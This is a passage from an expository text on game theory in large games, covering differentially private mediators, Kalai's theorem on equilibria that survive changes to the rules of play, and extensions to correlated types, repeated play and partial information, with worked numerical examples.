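A mediator can achieve this by adding noise. In the cinema game, it could count the people who prefer the cinema, add a random number, and choose the cinema if the noisy count is above half. If the noise follows a Laplace distribution, whose probability density falls by a factor of e^ρ for each unit away from zero, then changing one report changes the probability of any outcome by at most that factor. For ρ = 0.05, the noise has an average size of about 20 people. One report can then shift the probability of choosing the cinema by at most 2.5 percentage points, so a liar gains at most 0.005 instead of 0.2.

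In most games, the action a mediator suggests to a player has to depend heavily on that player's type to be a good response. *Robust Mediators in Large Games* (Kearns, Pai and colleagues, 2015) therefore uses joint differential privacy, which limits only how much a player's report can affect the suggestions that the other players receive.

Honest reporting is then nearly optimal. Suppose the mediator meets this condition with parameters ρ and κ, and that with probability at least 1 − β its suggestions form a pure η-equilibrium for the reported types. If everybody else reports honestly and follows the suggestions, no player can gain more than

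η + ρ + κ + β

by lying, opting out or ignoring the suggestion. To see why, leave aside the cases of probability β in which the mediator fails. An honest player's suggested action is within η of the best response to whatever the others do. Suppose a liar could go further and always choose the exact best response to the others' actions. The lie changes only how likely the others' various actions are, and since payoffs lie between 0 and 1, this raises the expected payoff from always responding perfectly by at most ρ + κ. With η = 0.03, ρ = 0.05 and κ = β = 0.001, lying gains at most 0.082.

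This privacy cap differs from the bound on pivotal players. Suppose each person in the cinema game is equally likely to prefer either place, independently of the others. Then nobody has any influence on the odd-or-even mediator, and nobody expects to gain from lying. But this protection depends on the other reports being independent and unknown to the liar. The privacy cap comes from the mediator's own noise, so it holds for every player and every combination of reports, even when types are closely linked or someone has seen all the other reports. The pivotal-player bound still allows a few people to have a great deal of influence, but it applies to any rule, whereas a mediator has to be designed to satisfy the privacy cap, which makes its suggestions less accurate.

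### What private mediators can achieve

Kearns and colleagues build a mediator for congestion games, in which players choose among facilities such as roads and the cost of each depends only on how many people use it. The mediator simulates players taking turns to switch to better routes, but shows them only noisy counts of the traffic. When λ is low, a player who has just switched has no good reason to switch again until many others have moved. Each player therefore switches only a limited number of times, so moderate noise is enough to hide any one player's effect on the counts.

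For large games in general, their mediator simulates a learning process in which each player keeps shifting probability towards actions that have done well, using noisy payoffs. This leads to an approximate correlated equilibrium, a random plan in which each player does best to follow their own suggestion, given what it reveals about the others' suggestions. For example, a driver with a green light does best to go, because the cross traffic has a red. But someone who lies about their type receives a different suggestion, from which they may learn something more useful about the others. This mediator therefore has to be able to verify participants' types, though players can still opt out. The congestion mediator does not need to verify types, because its suggestions are good responses even for a player who knows what everyone else will do.

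Nobody knows whether every large game has a private mediator that works without verifying types. Kearns and colleagues point out that such a mediator could not run efficiently in general if it relied on Nash equilibria, because finding them is PPAD-hard even without the privacy requirement.

The guarantee improves slowly as the number of players grows. If λ is of order 1/n and each player has k actions, a player can gain at most order √(k log n)/n^(1/4) by deviating under the general mediator, up to further logarithmic factors. With two actions, this expression is 0.43 for 10,000 players, 0.17 for a million and 0.06 for a hundred million. The actual guarantee also depends on constants, but these figures suggest that it is weak for a town and may be useful for an app with users across a continent.

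*Privacy and Truthful Equilibrium Selection for Aggregative Games* (2014) extends the mediator that needs no verification to large games in which each player's payoff depends on the other players' actions only through a few summary quantities. This class includes anonymous games. The mediator can also aim for an equilibrium that scores well on a chosen linear objective, rather than whichever one its calculation reaches.

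## Kalai's theorem: equilibria that survive changes in the rules of play

A mediator adds a step to a game, but steps can also arise without anyone planning them. People choose one after another instead of all at once, read opinion polls, talk to friends, and change their minds after seeing what others did. Any of these can destroy a Nash equilibrium, and someone analysing a real situation rarely knows which will happen. Ehud Kalai proved that in a broad class of large games, every equilibrium of the game in which all players choose once and at the same time remains an approximate equilibrium when the rules change in these ways.

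### The computer-choice game

In Kalai's main example, each of n players chooses one of two computers, I or M. Each player is equally likely to prefer I or M, independently of the others, and knows only their own preference. A player gets 0.1 for choosing their favourite, plus 0.9 times the share of the others who choose the same computer.

It is an equilibrium for everyone to choose their favourite computer. Each player then expects half of the others to choose each computer, so choosing their favourite gives an expected payoff of 0.1 + 0.45 = 0.55, while choosing the other gives 0.45. Everyone choosing I regardless of taste is also an equilibrium, and so is everyone choosing M.

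With two players, the equilibrium in which each chooses their favourite depends on their choosing at the same time. If the second player prefers I but sees that the first has chosen M, choosing I gives the second player 0.1 and choosing M gives 0.9, so copying is better. The two players' tastes differ in this way half the time.

Now suppose that 1,001 players choose one after another and everyone sees all the earlier choices. Let s be the share of the other 1,000 who end up with I. Someone who prefers I gets 0.1 + 0.9s from I and 0.9(1 − s) from M, so M is better only if s is below 4/9. If the later players choose their favourites, about half of them will choose I, and the expected value of s can fall below 4/9 only if at least 112 earlier players chose M. So the first 112 players never have a reason to abandon their favourite, and later players have one only if the other option already has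 a large lead.

Players may also learn the full result and wish they had chosen differently. Someone who chose I regrets it if 444 or fewer of the other 1,000 did the same, which means that I has at most 445 users in all. So somebody has a regret only if one of the computers ends up with 445 users or fewer out of 1,001, a share that misses one half by at least 0.0554. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of this is at most

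2·exp(−2 × 1,001 × 0.0554²) ≈ 0.43%.

The true probability is about 0.05%. It does not fall steadily as the group grows:

| Players | Somebody regrets their choice | Somebody could have gained more than 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 11 | 99.9% | 55% |
| 101 | 32% | 2.8% |
| 1,001 | 0.05% | 2 in a trillion |

With 11 players, regret is almost certain. Unless all eleven choose the same computer, the smaller group has at most five members, and each of them has chosen the same computer as at most four of the ten others.

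### Hindsight stability

An equilibrium is (ε, ρ) hindsight-stable if, with probability at least 1 − ρ, no player could gain more than ε by changing their own action after learning everyone's types and actions. Kalai (2001), in *Ex-Post Stability in Large Games*, calls this the approximate ex-post Nash property.

One equilibrium can satisfy the definition with many different pairs of numbers. With 1,001 players, the calculation above shows that the equilibrium in favourites is (0, 0.0043) hindsight-stable. It is also (0.05, 0.0000018) hindsight-stable, because a player could gain more than 0.05 only if one computer had 417 users or fewer, and by Hoeffding's inequality the probability of that is below 0.0000018.

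In a pure equilibrium without private types, no player regrets their choice, so regret can come only from random types and random choices. In certain large games, this randomness nearly averages out.

### Altered versions of a game

Revising a choice after seeing the result is only one way to change the rules. Kalai's 2006 survey defines an alteration of a game G as any finite game, with as many rounds as one likes, that meets these conditions:

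- The players include all the players of G, and possibly outsiders.
- At the start, chance draws the types of G's players with the same probabilities as in G, and each learns their own.
- Every way the altered game can end assigns one final action in G to each of G's players.
- G's players receive the payoffs that G gives for those types and final actions.
- For each of their actions in G, players have a plan that guarantees them that final action, whatever anyone else does.

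Under these conditions, players may move in any order, and the order may depend on earlier events or an outsider's decision. They may see some of the others' choices, make announcements, commit themselves, revise their choices, or let an agent choose for them. The conditions rule out a version of the computer-choice game in which a shop can refuse to sell someone the computer they want. They also rule out a version that charges people for changing their minds, since the charge would alter the payoffs.

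A player carries a strategy from G into the altered version by making the same random draw, then following a plan that guarantees the action drawn. Kalai calls this an adaptation. If a player chooses I with probability 0.2 in G, then with probability 0.2 she follows a plan that guarantees I, and otherwise she follows one that guarantees M. The random draw has to be the player's own. For a player who chooses I and M with equal probability in G, choosing I if a public coin lands heads and M if it lands tails is not an adaptation, because that plan guarantees neither action. If it were, many players could follow the same coin, and their choices would no longer be independent.

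An equilibrium of G is structurally robust if, in every alteration and for every adaptation, each of G's players still does best by following the adapted strategy. For large games, the useful notion is approximate. An equilibrium is (ε, ρ) structurally robust if, in every alteration and for every adaptation, there is at most probability ρ that play ever reaches a point where one of G's players could gain more than ε by departing from the adapted strategy. The gain is calculated over everything the player could do from that point on, including later revisions.

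Kalai developed this notion over several years. He called such equilibria information-proof in a first version from 2000, *Private Information in Large Games*. The 2004 article, *Large Robust Games*, calls them "extensively robust" and allows changes in the order of play, in what the original players know and in their chances to revise their choices. Kalai (2005), *Partially-Specified Large Games*, adds the outsiders.

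### The theorem

The theorem concerns a whole family of games with any number of players. All the games in the family draw their types and actions from the same finite lists, the payoffs are anonymous and satisfy the continuity condition that the expert game violates, and chance draws the players' types independently. For every ε > 0 there are then constants α and β, with β < 1, such that

every equilibrium of every n-player game in the family is (ε, αβⁿ) structurally robust.

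The failure probability αβⁿ falls exponentially in n, and the constants α and β are the same for all the games. The theorem covers mixed equilibria, bad equilibria and equilibria that nobody has calculated.

Kalai first proves that the equilibria are hindsight-stable, with a failure probability that falls exponentially, and then that hindsight stability implies robustness. The 2005 paper states the theorem with outsiders but omits the proof, noting that it is similar. The second step still holds with outsiders, because an outsider cannot change the final action of a player whose plan guarantees it.

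#### Step one: hindsight stability

Call a type together with an action a combination, such as "prefers I and chooses M". Suppose there are k possible combinations. By Hoeffding's inequality, the share of players with a given combination misses its expected value by more than δ with probability at most 2·exp(−2δ²n). The probability that any of the k shares does so is therefore at most

ρ = 2k·exp(−2δ²n).

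Call an outcome typical if all k shares are within δ of their expected values. Let Δ be the most by which a player's gain from switching from one action to another can differ between two typical outcomes. By continuity, Δ is small when δ is small, uniformly across the family of games.

Suppose that in some typical outcome a player could gain r by switching. The same switch then gains at least r − Δ in every other typical outcome where the player has the same type, and it loses at most 1 in the rest. Let q be the probability of an outcome that is not typical, given the player's own type and action. Before play, the switch has an expected gain of at least (r − Δ)(1 − q) − q. In equilibrium this cannot be positive, or the player would have switched already. So

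r ≤ Δ + q/(1 − q).

Regrets fall below ε if we choose δ so that Δ < ε/2 and then take n large enough that q/(1 − q) < ε/2. The failure probability has the form αβⁿ, with α = 2k and β = exp(−2δ²).

These bounds are conservative. For the going-out game with h = 0.4 and 2,000 players, taking δ = 0.04 bounds regrets by about 0.09, with a failure probability of about 0.7%. Applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the share of people who are out shows that the probability of a regret larger than 0.09 in the symmetric equilibrium is below one in ten trillion. The general formula is much looser because it has to cover every equilibrium of every game in the family.

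#### Step two: from hindsight to every altered version

If a player would never regret a choice after learning everything, the player would never regret it after learning only part of the story. But if full information would rarely cause regret, partial information can cause it more often. Kalai gives the example of a parent who decides not to insure a child's car. Suppose the child is late home on 2% of nights and has an accident on 0.1% of nights, always when late. A parent who always learned the full truth would regret the decision on 0.1% of nights. A parent who knows only that the child is late faces a 5% risk of an accident, and so may badly want insurance on 2% of nights.

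However, alarming news cannot be much more common than the event it warns of. If an accident happens with probability 0.001, news that raises its probability to 5% or more can arrive with probability at most 0.001/0.05 = 2%, since otherwise accidents would be more frequent than they are. Kalai's lemma applies this reasoning to games:

If an equilibrium of an n-player game is (ε, ρ) hindsight-stable, then for any ζ > 0 it is (ε + ζ, nρ/ζ) structurally robust.

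To prove it, take any altered version, let everyone follow an adaptation of the equilibrium, and fix one player i. Let W be the set of outcomes, meaning everyone's types and final actions, in which player i could gain more than ε by switching to another action. Each adaptation leads to the same actions with the same probabilities as in the original game, so the outcomes also have the same probabilities, and Pr(W) ≤ ρ.

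Suppose player i reaches some point D in the altered game and considers departing from the plan. Nothing that i does can affect the others' final actions. Those who have already chosen will not revise, and those who have not will choose as they had planned whatever they see. A departure can therefore change only i's own final action. In an outcome outside W, a different final action gains at most ε. In an outcome in W it gains at most 1, because payoffs lie between 0 and 1. So the expected gain at D is at most

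Pr(W | D) + ε.

This also covers a plan to wait for more news before deciding, since such a plan still ends in a single final action in each outcome. If the expected gain at D exceeds ε + ζ, then Pr(W | D) > ζ, so a player can be strongly tempted only by news that makes W sufficiently likely.

It remains to show that such news is rare. Let V be the event that player i reaches at least one point with an expected gain of more than ε + ζ, and let D₁, D₂, … be the possible first points of this kind. No play of the game passes through two of them as its first, so their probabilities add up to Pr(V). Therefore

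ρ ≥ Pr(W) ≥ Pr(W | D₁)·Pr(D₁) + Pr(W | D₂)·Pr(D₂) + … ≥ ζ·Pr(V),

and Pr(V) is at most ρ/ζ. Since there are n players, the probability that any of them is ever strongly tempted is at most nρ/ζ, which completes the proof.

For the computer-choice game with 1,001 players, with ε = 0.05, ρ = 0.0000018 and ζ = 0.05, the lemma implies that under any permitted rules, the probability that some player ever reaches a point where they could gain more than 0.1 is at most about 3.6%. Splitting the 0.1 into ε = 0.07 and ζ = 0.03 instead lowers the bound to about 0.12%, because ρ falls so quickly as ε grows. With ε = 0 and ρ = 0.0043, the bound is 43, which is uninformative because a probability is never more than 1.

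The exponential rate in step one matters because the bound nρ/ζ contains a factor of n. If ρ fell only in proportion to 1/n, the bound would not fall at all. Gradwohl and Kalai avoid this factor with a version of robustness that limits the probability that a given player is tempted, rather than the probability that any player is.

### Mixed equilibria that purify themselves

Under Kalai's conditions, if the players play any mixed equilibrium, their resulting actions will almost certainly form an approximate pure equilibrium, so neither they nor a mediator has to calculate one.

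Kalai illustrates this with a large version of matching pennies, in which men and women each choose heads or tails. Each man's payoff is the share of the women whose choice he matches, and each woman's payoff is the share of the men whose choice she does not match. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women all toss coins, there is at least a 97% chance that between 45% and 55% of each group show heads. In that case, nobody could gain more than 0.1 by turning their coin over.

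If each player knows only their own type, the resulting actions are still approximately an equilibrium of the game in which everybody knows everybody's type. A player who learned the others' types would therefore gain little by changing their action.

With a continuum of players, the result becomes exact. Khan, Rath and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic uncertainty and the ex post Nash property in large games*, proved that a mixed profile of a continuum game is an equilibrium if and only if the actions it produces leave only a negligible set of players with a regret. Their proof depends on a version of the law of large numbers in which the average of a continuum of independent draws has no error. In a finite game some error always remains, but Chen and colleagues show that it shrinks as the game grows. When players use strategies from a symmetric equilibrium of the continuum version, the probability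 that the resulting actions form a pure approximate equilibrium tends to one.

Hindsight stability also makes the size of a crowd predictable. In the going-out game with h = 0.4, if the share of people who are out were far below 0.6, those at home would regret staying in, and if it were far above 0.6, those who are out would regret going. In a large town, the share is therefore close to 0.6 in every equilibrium, whether or not it is symmetric. Gradwohl and Kalai point out that this helps in comparing policies. A measure that raised the value of staying home to 0.5 would bring the share close to 0.5 with near certainty. A policy equally likely to produce a share of 0.25 or 0.75 would have the same average effect but very different consequences for the town.

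### Prices that tell traders nothing new

Economists often assume that a market is in a rational expectations equilibrium, in which each trader makes the best trade given their own information and what they can infer from the market price. The idea is awkward for game theory because the price depends on the traders' choices, yet they must know it when they choose.

Kalai's 2006 survey shows how a large market avoids this problem. Each trader owns either a banana or an apple, and all traders simultaneously decide whether to keep their fruit or offer it for the other kind. The price of an apple in bananas is (bananas offered + 1) / (apples offered + 1). If traders offer 199 bananas and 99 apples, each apple exchanges for two bananas.

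Suppose there are two owners of each fruit and each offers it with probability one half. The price can then range from 1/3 to 3, and a trader who sees it will often want to trade again. With 1,000 owners of each, the price lies between about 0.82 and 1.22 with probability at least 97%. As the market grows, traders can predict the price more closely, so seeing it gives them almost no reason to change their decision. Kalai concludes that equilibria of such games have the rational expectations property even though the model does not assume it, and that they keep it if trading happens in stages and traders can see the price change.

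The price formula is not continuous everywhere. If nobody offers anything, the price is 1, and a single banana raises it to 2 however large the market is. Kalai needs continuity only near the expected play, so the argument works for equilibria with plenty of trade in both fruits but not for those with a nearly empty market. The argument also fails if one trader has important inside information, as the expert does in the expert game.

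Kalai acknowledges that the theorem also assumes that players know the probabilities with which everyone's types are drawn. Suppose people in the computer-choice game believe that tastes are evenly divided, while in fact each person prefers M with probability 0.6. Everyone chooses their favourite, about 40% end up with I, and each of them could gain about 0.08 by switching. A larger group only makes it more certain that those who chose I will regret it.

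### Studying a game apart from its surroundings

Kalai's 2005 paper opens with the example of its own audience deciding whether to attend a conference. People had to register on a website before a deadline, and each person's payoff depended on who else came. Nobody knew in what order people would register, who would talk to whom, or who could see the list of registrants. An analyst can ignore these details and calculate an equilibrium as if everyone decided at once, because it will remain an approximate equilibrium however people actually register.

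The same holds when a game is part of a larger world, as long as that world meets the conditions for an alteration. Outsiders may advise, persuade or inform the players and may have any payoffs of their own. Players who keep their strategies from the original game still do nearly as well as they can.

The condition on payoffs is more demanding than it looks. Gradwohl and Kalai mention people who go out to look for work. Their gains depend on what employers do, so the going-out game has to include employers. Payoffs can also carry over from one game to the next. If people with fixed tastes play the going-out game on two successive days, a person's choice on the first day could affect the second. Gradwohl and Kalai show that treating the days separately is still an approximate equilibrium, because the first day's turnout was predictable and so reveals almost nothing. They leave open how far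 this reasoning extends.

Robustness can be a drawback, because bad equilibria survive too. In the computer-choice game, players expect 0.55 if all choose their favourites and 0.95 on average if all choose the same computer. Suppose an outsider offers to choose on behalf of anyone who asks, and is paid for giving all these people the same machine. This creates a much better equilibrium, in which everyone lets the outsider choose. The old equilibrium remains, however, because a player gains nothing by being the only one to accept the offer. A reformer who may not remove options or change payoffs cannot abolish a bad equilibrium of a large game, and can only try to make a better one more attractive. Kalai suggests this as a reason why inefficient keyboards and systems of measurement persist.

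The theorem guarantees that the old equilibria remain under the new rules, but the altered game may have others, so the theorem does not predict what people will do. Kalai notes that only equilibria of the simultaneous game can survive every alteration, because the simultaneous game is one of its own alterations.

### Other types, actions and players

Step one needs finitely many types and actions because it bounds the share of players with each combination separately. If each player can name any price to the cent up to 100 dollars, there are 10,000 actions, and the factor 2k is 20,000. If players can name any real number, k is infinite and the bound is useless. Carmona and Podczeck (2012), in *Ex-post stability of Bayes–Nash equilibria of large games*, prove approximate hindsight stability for anonymous games in which the types and actions come from any compact metric space, such as a finite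 list or all the prices between 0 and 100.

Deb and Kalai (2015), in *Stability in large Bayesian games with heterogeneous players*, drop anonymity too, but require the lower Lipschitz constant described earlier. A town of 100,000 people, in which each cares only about their own 20,000 neighbours, shows why anonymity isn't needed. For any one person, the share of neighbours who go out differs from its expected value by 0.05 or more with probability at most 2·exp(−100). The probability that this happens to anyone in the town is at most 100,000 times that, which is still far below 10⁻³⁶. This calculation works even if no two people have the same neighbours, and it doesn't use the share of the whole town that goes out.

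Kalai's lemma uses neither anonymity nor continuity. It turns any result on hindsight stability into one on robustness, as long as the failure probability falls faster than 1/n. Gradwohl and Kalai therefore also apply the later theorems to structural robustness. All of these theorems assume that players' types are independent, and the conclusion can fail badly if a common cause links the types.

### What happens after an unexpected move

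Kalai's theorem guarantees approximate Nash equilibria, but many game theorists want a stronger condition, subgame perfection, when players move in sequence, because a Nash equilibrium can rest on a threat that nobody would carry out. An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if the players' strategies are still an equilibrium from every point the game could reach, including points it reaches only if somebody makes a mistake. Kalai's definition covers only incentives to deviate that arise while everyone follows their strategy. In the sequential computer-choice game, suppose that the first 500 of the 1,001 players all choose M. The next player who prefers I would then gain 0.35 by choosing M instead of following the strategy "choose your favourite whatever you see". The theorem still holds because the probability of such a start is one in 2⁵⁰⁰.

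No theorem of this kind could guarantee subgame perfection in every altered version of a game. In the battle of the sexes, a man and a woman each choose a computer, I or M. Both want to match, but he would rather match on I and she on M. If she chooses first and he sees her choice, the only subgame-perfect outcome is that both choose M. If he chooses first and she sees his choice, the only one is that both choose I. So no outcome is subgame-perfect under both orders, although both choosing I is a Nash equilibrium under either.

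Suppose the woman moves first and in equilibrium both choose I, with the man planning to choose I whatever she does. The standard objection is that his plan is not credible. If she chooses M, his best response is to follow her, which leaves her better off, so she should choose M.

Kalai replies that the objection weakens as the number of players grows. Suppose a million women choose in turn, followed by a million men, and everyone sees all the earlier choices. A man who chooses I gets the share of the whole population that chooses I, and a man who chooses M gets 0.9 times the share that chooses M. For women, the factor of 0.9 applies to I instead. The only subgame-perfect outcome is again that everyone chooses M. If everyone before the last man has chosen M, he will too. The man before him can count on this, and so on back to the first woman.

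In the equilibrium where everyone chooses I, the first woman gets 0.9. If she chooses M instead and nobody follows, she gets almost nothing. She does better with M only if more than 1.8 million of the two million people end up on M, so at least 800,000 of the men must join practically all the women. She must therefore trust that the next woman trusts the one after her, and so on through the whole population, rather than just trust that one man will respond sensibly to what he sees. Kalai compares such a deviation to a move to a different equilibrium, which more than a million people would have to believe in at the same time.

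He estimates that at least a million people must deviate from the plan to choose I before it stops being best for anyone, assuming the rest keep to it. With these payoffs the number is slightly lower, because a woman prefers M once about 947,000 women before her have chosen it. A man who expects the other men to choose I still prefers I even if all the women have chosen M, because he gets 0.5 from I and 0.45 from M. If matching on I were worth 0.5 times as much to a woman as matching on M, instead of 0.9 times, she would still prefer I until about 667,000 people had deviated.

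Kalai and Alejandro Neme had proposed a measure of this in 1992 that grades an equilibrium by the number of deviations after which its strategies remain optimal. By that measure, the equilibrium on I gets closer to full subgame perfection as the population grows. Kalai supports the point with this example but does not prove a general theorem. The reply also depends on people doubting one another's reasoning. If all two million could be certain that everyone would reason backwards from the last man, the first woman should choose M, however many people moved after her.

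## Linked types, abrupt payoffs and partial information

Kalai's theorem assumes that players' types are independent and that no single player has much effect on another's payoff. The first assumption fails when people follow the same news, and the second can fail when there are votes or capacity limits. When a common cause links the types, an equilibrium can be badly unstable however many players there are, although players who meet repeatedly may learn to avoid this instability. When payoffs are abrupt but types are independent, an equilibrium still withstands small leaks of information.

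### A common cause

Gradwohl and Kalai show the effect of a common cause with a version of the going-out game. Tonight's television programme is equally likely to be good or bad. Each player is a viewer with probability 2/3. Viewers know which it is, and they stay home if it is good and go out if it is bad. Non-viewers don't care about the programme and have the usual payoffs, with h = 0.5.

In the symmetric equilibrium, non-viewers go out with probability 1/2. The expected share of others who are out is then also 1/2, so both choices have the same expected payoff. But in a large town, the actual share is about 1/6 if the programme is good and about 5/6 if it is bad, so the payoff from going out is 5/6 in the first case and 1/6 in the second. Whatever a non-viewer chooses, there is a 50% chance that the other choice would have given a payoff higher by 1/3.

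The problem remains however the non-viewers behave. If the programme is good, at most about a third of the town goes out, so any non-viewer who stayed home could have gained at least 1/6 by going out. If it is bad, at least about two thirds go out, so any non-viewer who went out could have gained at least 1/6 by staying home.

The variance of the share who are out stays close to 1/9 however many players are added, whereas it would be at most 1/(4n) if players chose independently. Hoeffding's inequality applies only once the quality of the programme is fixed, and adding players does not average out the uncertainty about quality. *Incomplete-information games in large populations with anonymity* (Hellwig, 2022) shows that uncertainty in a large population splits into a part common to everybody and a part specific to individuals whenever the players' types are exchangeable, meaning that swapping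 players leaves the joint probabilities unchanged. A law of large numbers holds only for the individual part.

The equilibrium is also sensitive to changes in the rules. Suppose a non-viewer plans to go out but first sees one other person, picked at random, leave home. That raises the probability of a bad programme from 1/2 to 5/6. Going out now has an expected payoff of 0.28, so the non-viewer gains 0.22 by staying home. This single observation makes staying home better whether the town has a hundred people or a million.

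Regret is small when the common cause affects few players. If a share d of the town are viewers, non-viewers who choose wrongly could have gained about d/2 by choosing differently. With 10% viewers, that is only 0.05.

### Weaker forms of independence

Types can also depend on each other without a single common cause. Gradwohl and Kalai report that Ronen Gradwohl and Omer Reingold extended the robustness results in 2007 to types that are only pairwise independent. Averages are less reliable under pairwise independence. The probability that the average of N such quantities misses its expected value by δ or more is at most 1/(4Nδ²), which is 10% for N = 1,000 and δ = 0.05. Under full independence, Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound of 1.3%, which falls exponentially as N grows instead of in proportion to 1/N.

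The slower rate matters because Kalai's step from hindsight stability to robustness multiplies the failure probability by n. The pairwise independent signals that Gradwohl and colleagues use provide an example. With 1,023 players, there are 1,024 equally likely combinations of signals. In one of them everybody has signal 0, and in each of the others exactly 512 players have signal 1. Suppose the payoff from going out is 1 minus the share of others who are out, and the payoff from staying home is 0.55 for players with signal 0 and 0.45 for players with signal 1. It is an equilibrium for players with signal 0 to stay home and players with signal 1 to go out. Afterwards nobody regrets their choice, except in the one case in 1,024 where everybody stays home.

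Suppose an outsider knows everyone's signal and assigns each of the 1,023 ordinary combinations to a different player who stays home in it. When that combination comes up, the outsider tells the player, "Either this combination has come up, or everyone is at home." When everyone is at home, every player gets the message about their own combination. A player who hears it gives each possibility a probability of 1/2, so going out pays about 0.75 on average, compared with 0.55 at home. In every play of the game, at least one player therefore expects to gain about 0.2 by going out, although any particular player hears such a message in only two cases out of 1,024. Robustness under pairwise independence can therefore hold only for each player separately, as in Gradwohl and Kalai's definition.

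Slightly more independence restores the stronger conclusion. In *t-Wise Independence with Local Dependencies*, Gradwohl and Yehudayoff (2007) study quantities where any t are independent, and show that the probability of a miss is at most proportional to 1/n^(t/2). When t = 4, this bound is proportional to 1/n², so it still shrinks as n grows, even when multiplied by n. For a million players and a miss of 0.05, the bound is about 0.002%.

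They also allow some players to depend on each other in any way, as relatives or close friends might. In the resulting network, any t players with no links between them are independent. The proof divides the players into groups so that no two linked players share a group, then applies the usual bounds within each group. If nobody has more than d links, d + 1 groups are enough. When unlinked players are fully independent, an earlier bound by Svante Janson divides Hoeffding's exponent by the number of groups. A town of 10,000 in which everyone has at most nine links is then at least as predictable as 1,000 independent people. In the television example, everyone is linked to everyone else, so each player needs a separate group and the bound gives no information.

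Gradwohl and Reingold used the probability bound in Gradwohl and Yehudayoff's note to extend Kalai's theorem to limited correlation. Gradwohl and Kalai suggest that other bounds for dependent quantities, such as those of Pelekis and Ramon, could serve the same purpose. One version of Pelekis and Ramon's work, *Hoeffding's inequality for sums of weakly dependent random variables* (2015), has a theorem for networks of fair coin flips, but it is too weak for most games. The theorem doubles the usual bound for each player outside the largest group in which no two players are linked. For 1,000 people in 500 couples, this multiplies the bound by 2⁵⁰⁰, which makes it informative only for shares of heads above 89%.

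### Learning what the others know

Now suppose the programme is a daily series whose quality never changes, players keep their types, and a newspaper reports each evening how many people were out. After one day everybody knows the quality. If the series is good, all the non-viewers go out on the second day, so about a third of the town is out and the payoff from going out is 2/3. If it is bad, the non-viewers all stay home, two thirds of the town is out, and the payoff from going out would be only 1/3. From the second day on, nobody regrets their choice.

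*Compressed Equilibrium in Large Repeated Games of Incomplete Information* (Kalai and Shmaya, 2013) develops a general theory of such games. Chance first draws a state of nature, such as the quality of the series. Given the state, chance draws each player's type independently, so types are correlated only through the state. The players then play the same game m times. After each round they see a public outcome, which depends on the share of players with each type and action, and on noise. A player's payoff depends on their own type, their action and this outcome.

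Calculating an exact equilibrium of such a game is hard, since every player would have to keep track of how the crowd might vary by chance in every round and of what their own action might lead others to believe. Kalai and Shmaya define a compressed equilibrium, in which each player does as well as possible under two simplifications:

- Players assume that their own actions have no effect on the public outcome.
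- For each possible state, players replace the random shares of types and actions by their expected values.

Players remain uncertain about the state. On the first day of the series, a non-viewer believes the share of people out will be exactly 1/6 or 5/6, each with probability 1/2. Treating the share as 1/2 would wrongly average over the state.

Compressed equilibria are myopic, so verifying one only requires checking that each action is best for the current round. They also do not depend on the number of players, which players often do not know. This rules out equilibria such as everyone driving on the right if the number of drivers is even and on the left if it is odd.

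Kalai and Shmaya prove that compressed probabilities become accurate as the number of players grows, so every compressed equilibrium is an approximate equilibrium of the real game when there are enough players. Longer games need more players, because each round carries a small risk that the crowd strays from its expected behaviour, and over many rounds this becomes likely. Their theorem covers families of games in which the number of players, n, is greater than m^(2+δ), where m is the number of rounds and δ > 0 is fixed. With δ = 0.1, a game played daily for a month needs more than about 1,300 players to belong to the family, and one played daily for a year needs about 240,000. For every ε > 0 there is a number N such that, in every game of the family with more than N players, no player in a compressed equilibrium can gain more than ε by changing strategy. The theorem does not give a value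 for N.

Players base their next actions on the public outcomes they have seen. Without noise in those outcomes, a tiny difference in the count, such as one person more than half the town, could change what the whole population does from then on. Noise smooths such jumps, but it also slows learning. Suppose the players' only source is a newspaper that reports only whether the town was busy or quiet and is wrong one day in ten. Non-viewers then follow the majority of past reports. The chance that they choose wrongly is 10% on the second day, 0.9% on the sixth and 0.03% on the twelfth.

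According to Gradwohl and Kalai, a 2017 working paper by Kalai and Shmaya argues that this happens in general. Over time, play becomes predictable and hindsight-stable, as if the players "learn to be independent". By then Kalai and Shmaya had renamed their solution concept the imagined-continuum equilibrium.

Learning helps only if the state lasts. Suppose instead that the quality of the series changes with probability 0.1 each day, and that everyone knows yesterday's quality. After a good episode, the non-viewers all go out because the quality probably has not changed. One time in ten, the new episode is bad, so the viewers go out too, and every non-viewer could have gained 0.5 by staying home. That is more than the 1/3 they could have gained on the first day, though it happens much less often. Kalai and Shmaya keep the state and the types fixed throughout, and Gradwohl and Kalai list changing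 types as an open problem.

### Seeing a few of the others

Abrupt payoffs are a separate problem because one player's choice can change the result for everyone. In the expert game, a non-expert who learns everything regrets their choice half the time, however many players there are. But ordinary leaks rarely reveal everything. In *Partial exposure in large games*, Gradwohl and Reingold (2010) ask whether players would regret their choices after seeing the types and actions of only some of the others.

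Their result holds for every equilibrium of every large game with independent types and finitely many actions. If a player sees a random group of others that is not too large, then with high probability the player could gain only a little by choosing again. Payoffs are unrestricted and may change abruptly, depend on which player took which action, or depend heavily on a single expert.

The variance argument that limits the number of pivotal players also explains this result. Suppose a player has 10,000 opponents and sees 100 of them, chosen at random. Divide all the opponents at random into 100 groups of 100, and treat each group as one player whose signal consists of all its members' types and actions. The groups' signals are independent. The amounts by which they separately account for the variance of a payoff therefore add up to at most the whole variance, which is never more than 1/4.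 On average, each group accounts for at most 1/400. The group that the player sees is no different from any other, so seeing it changes the player's forecast of the payoff by an amount with a standard deviation of at most √(1/400) = 0.05. With k observed players out of n, the limit is

½·√(k/n).

At equilibrium, no other action has a higher expected payoff than the player's own. With two actions, seeing the sample changes the gap between their expected payoffs by an amount with a standard deviation of at most 0.1. Upward and downward changes balance on average, so the chance to choose again is worth at most half that standard deviation, or 0.05. Gradwohl and Reingold draw a similar conclusion for players who must give up a small part of their payoff to look at others. These players choose not to look, and the original equilibrium survives.

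The expert game shows that the limit on the variance cannot be improved. A sample of 100 from 10,000 opponents includes the expert with probability 1%. If it does, the player learns which computer is better; otherwise the player learns nothing. The average variance of the forecast is therefore 1% of 1/4, which is exactly 1/400. The sample is worth only 0.005, much less than 0.05, because it raises the player's payoff, by 1, only if it includes the expert and the player would otherwise have guessed wrong, which happens with probability 0.005.

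This guarantee applies to each player separately. If each of the 10,000 non-experts sees their own random sample of 100, about 100 of them see the expert, and about 50 of those want to switch. So at least one player is almost certain to have a large regret, as in the example with the outsider.

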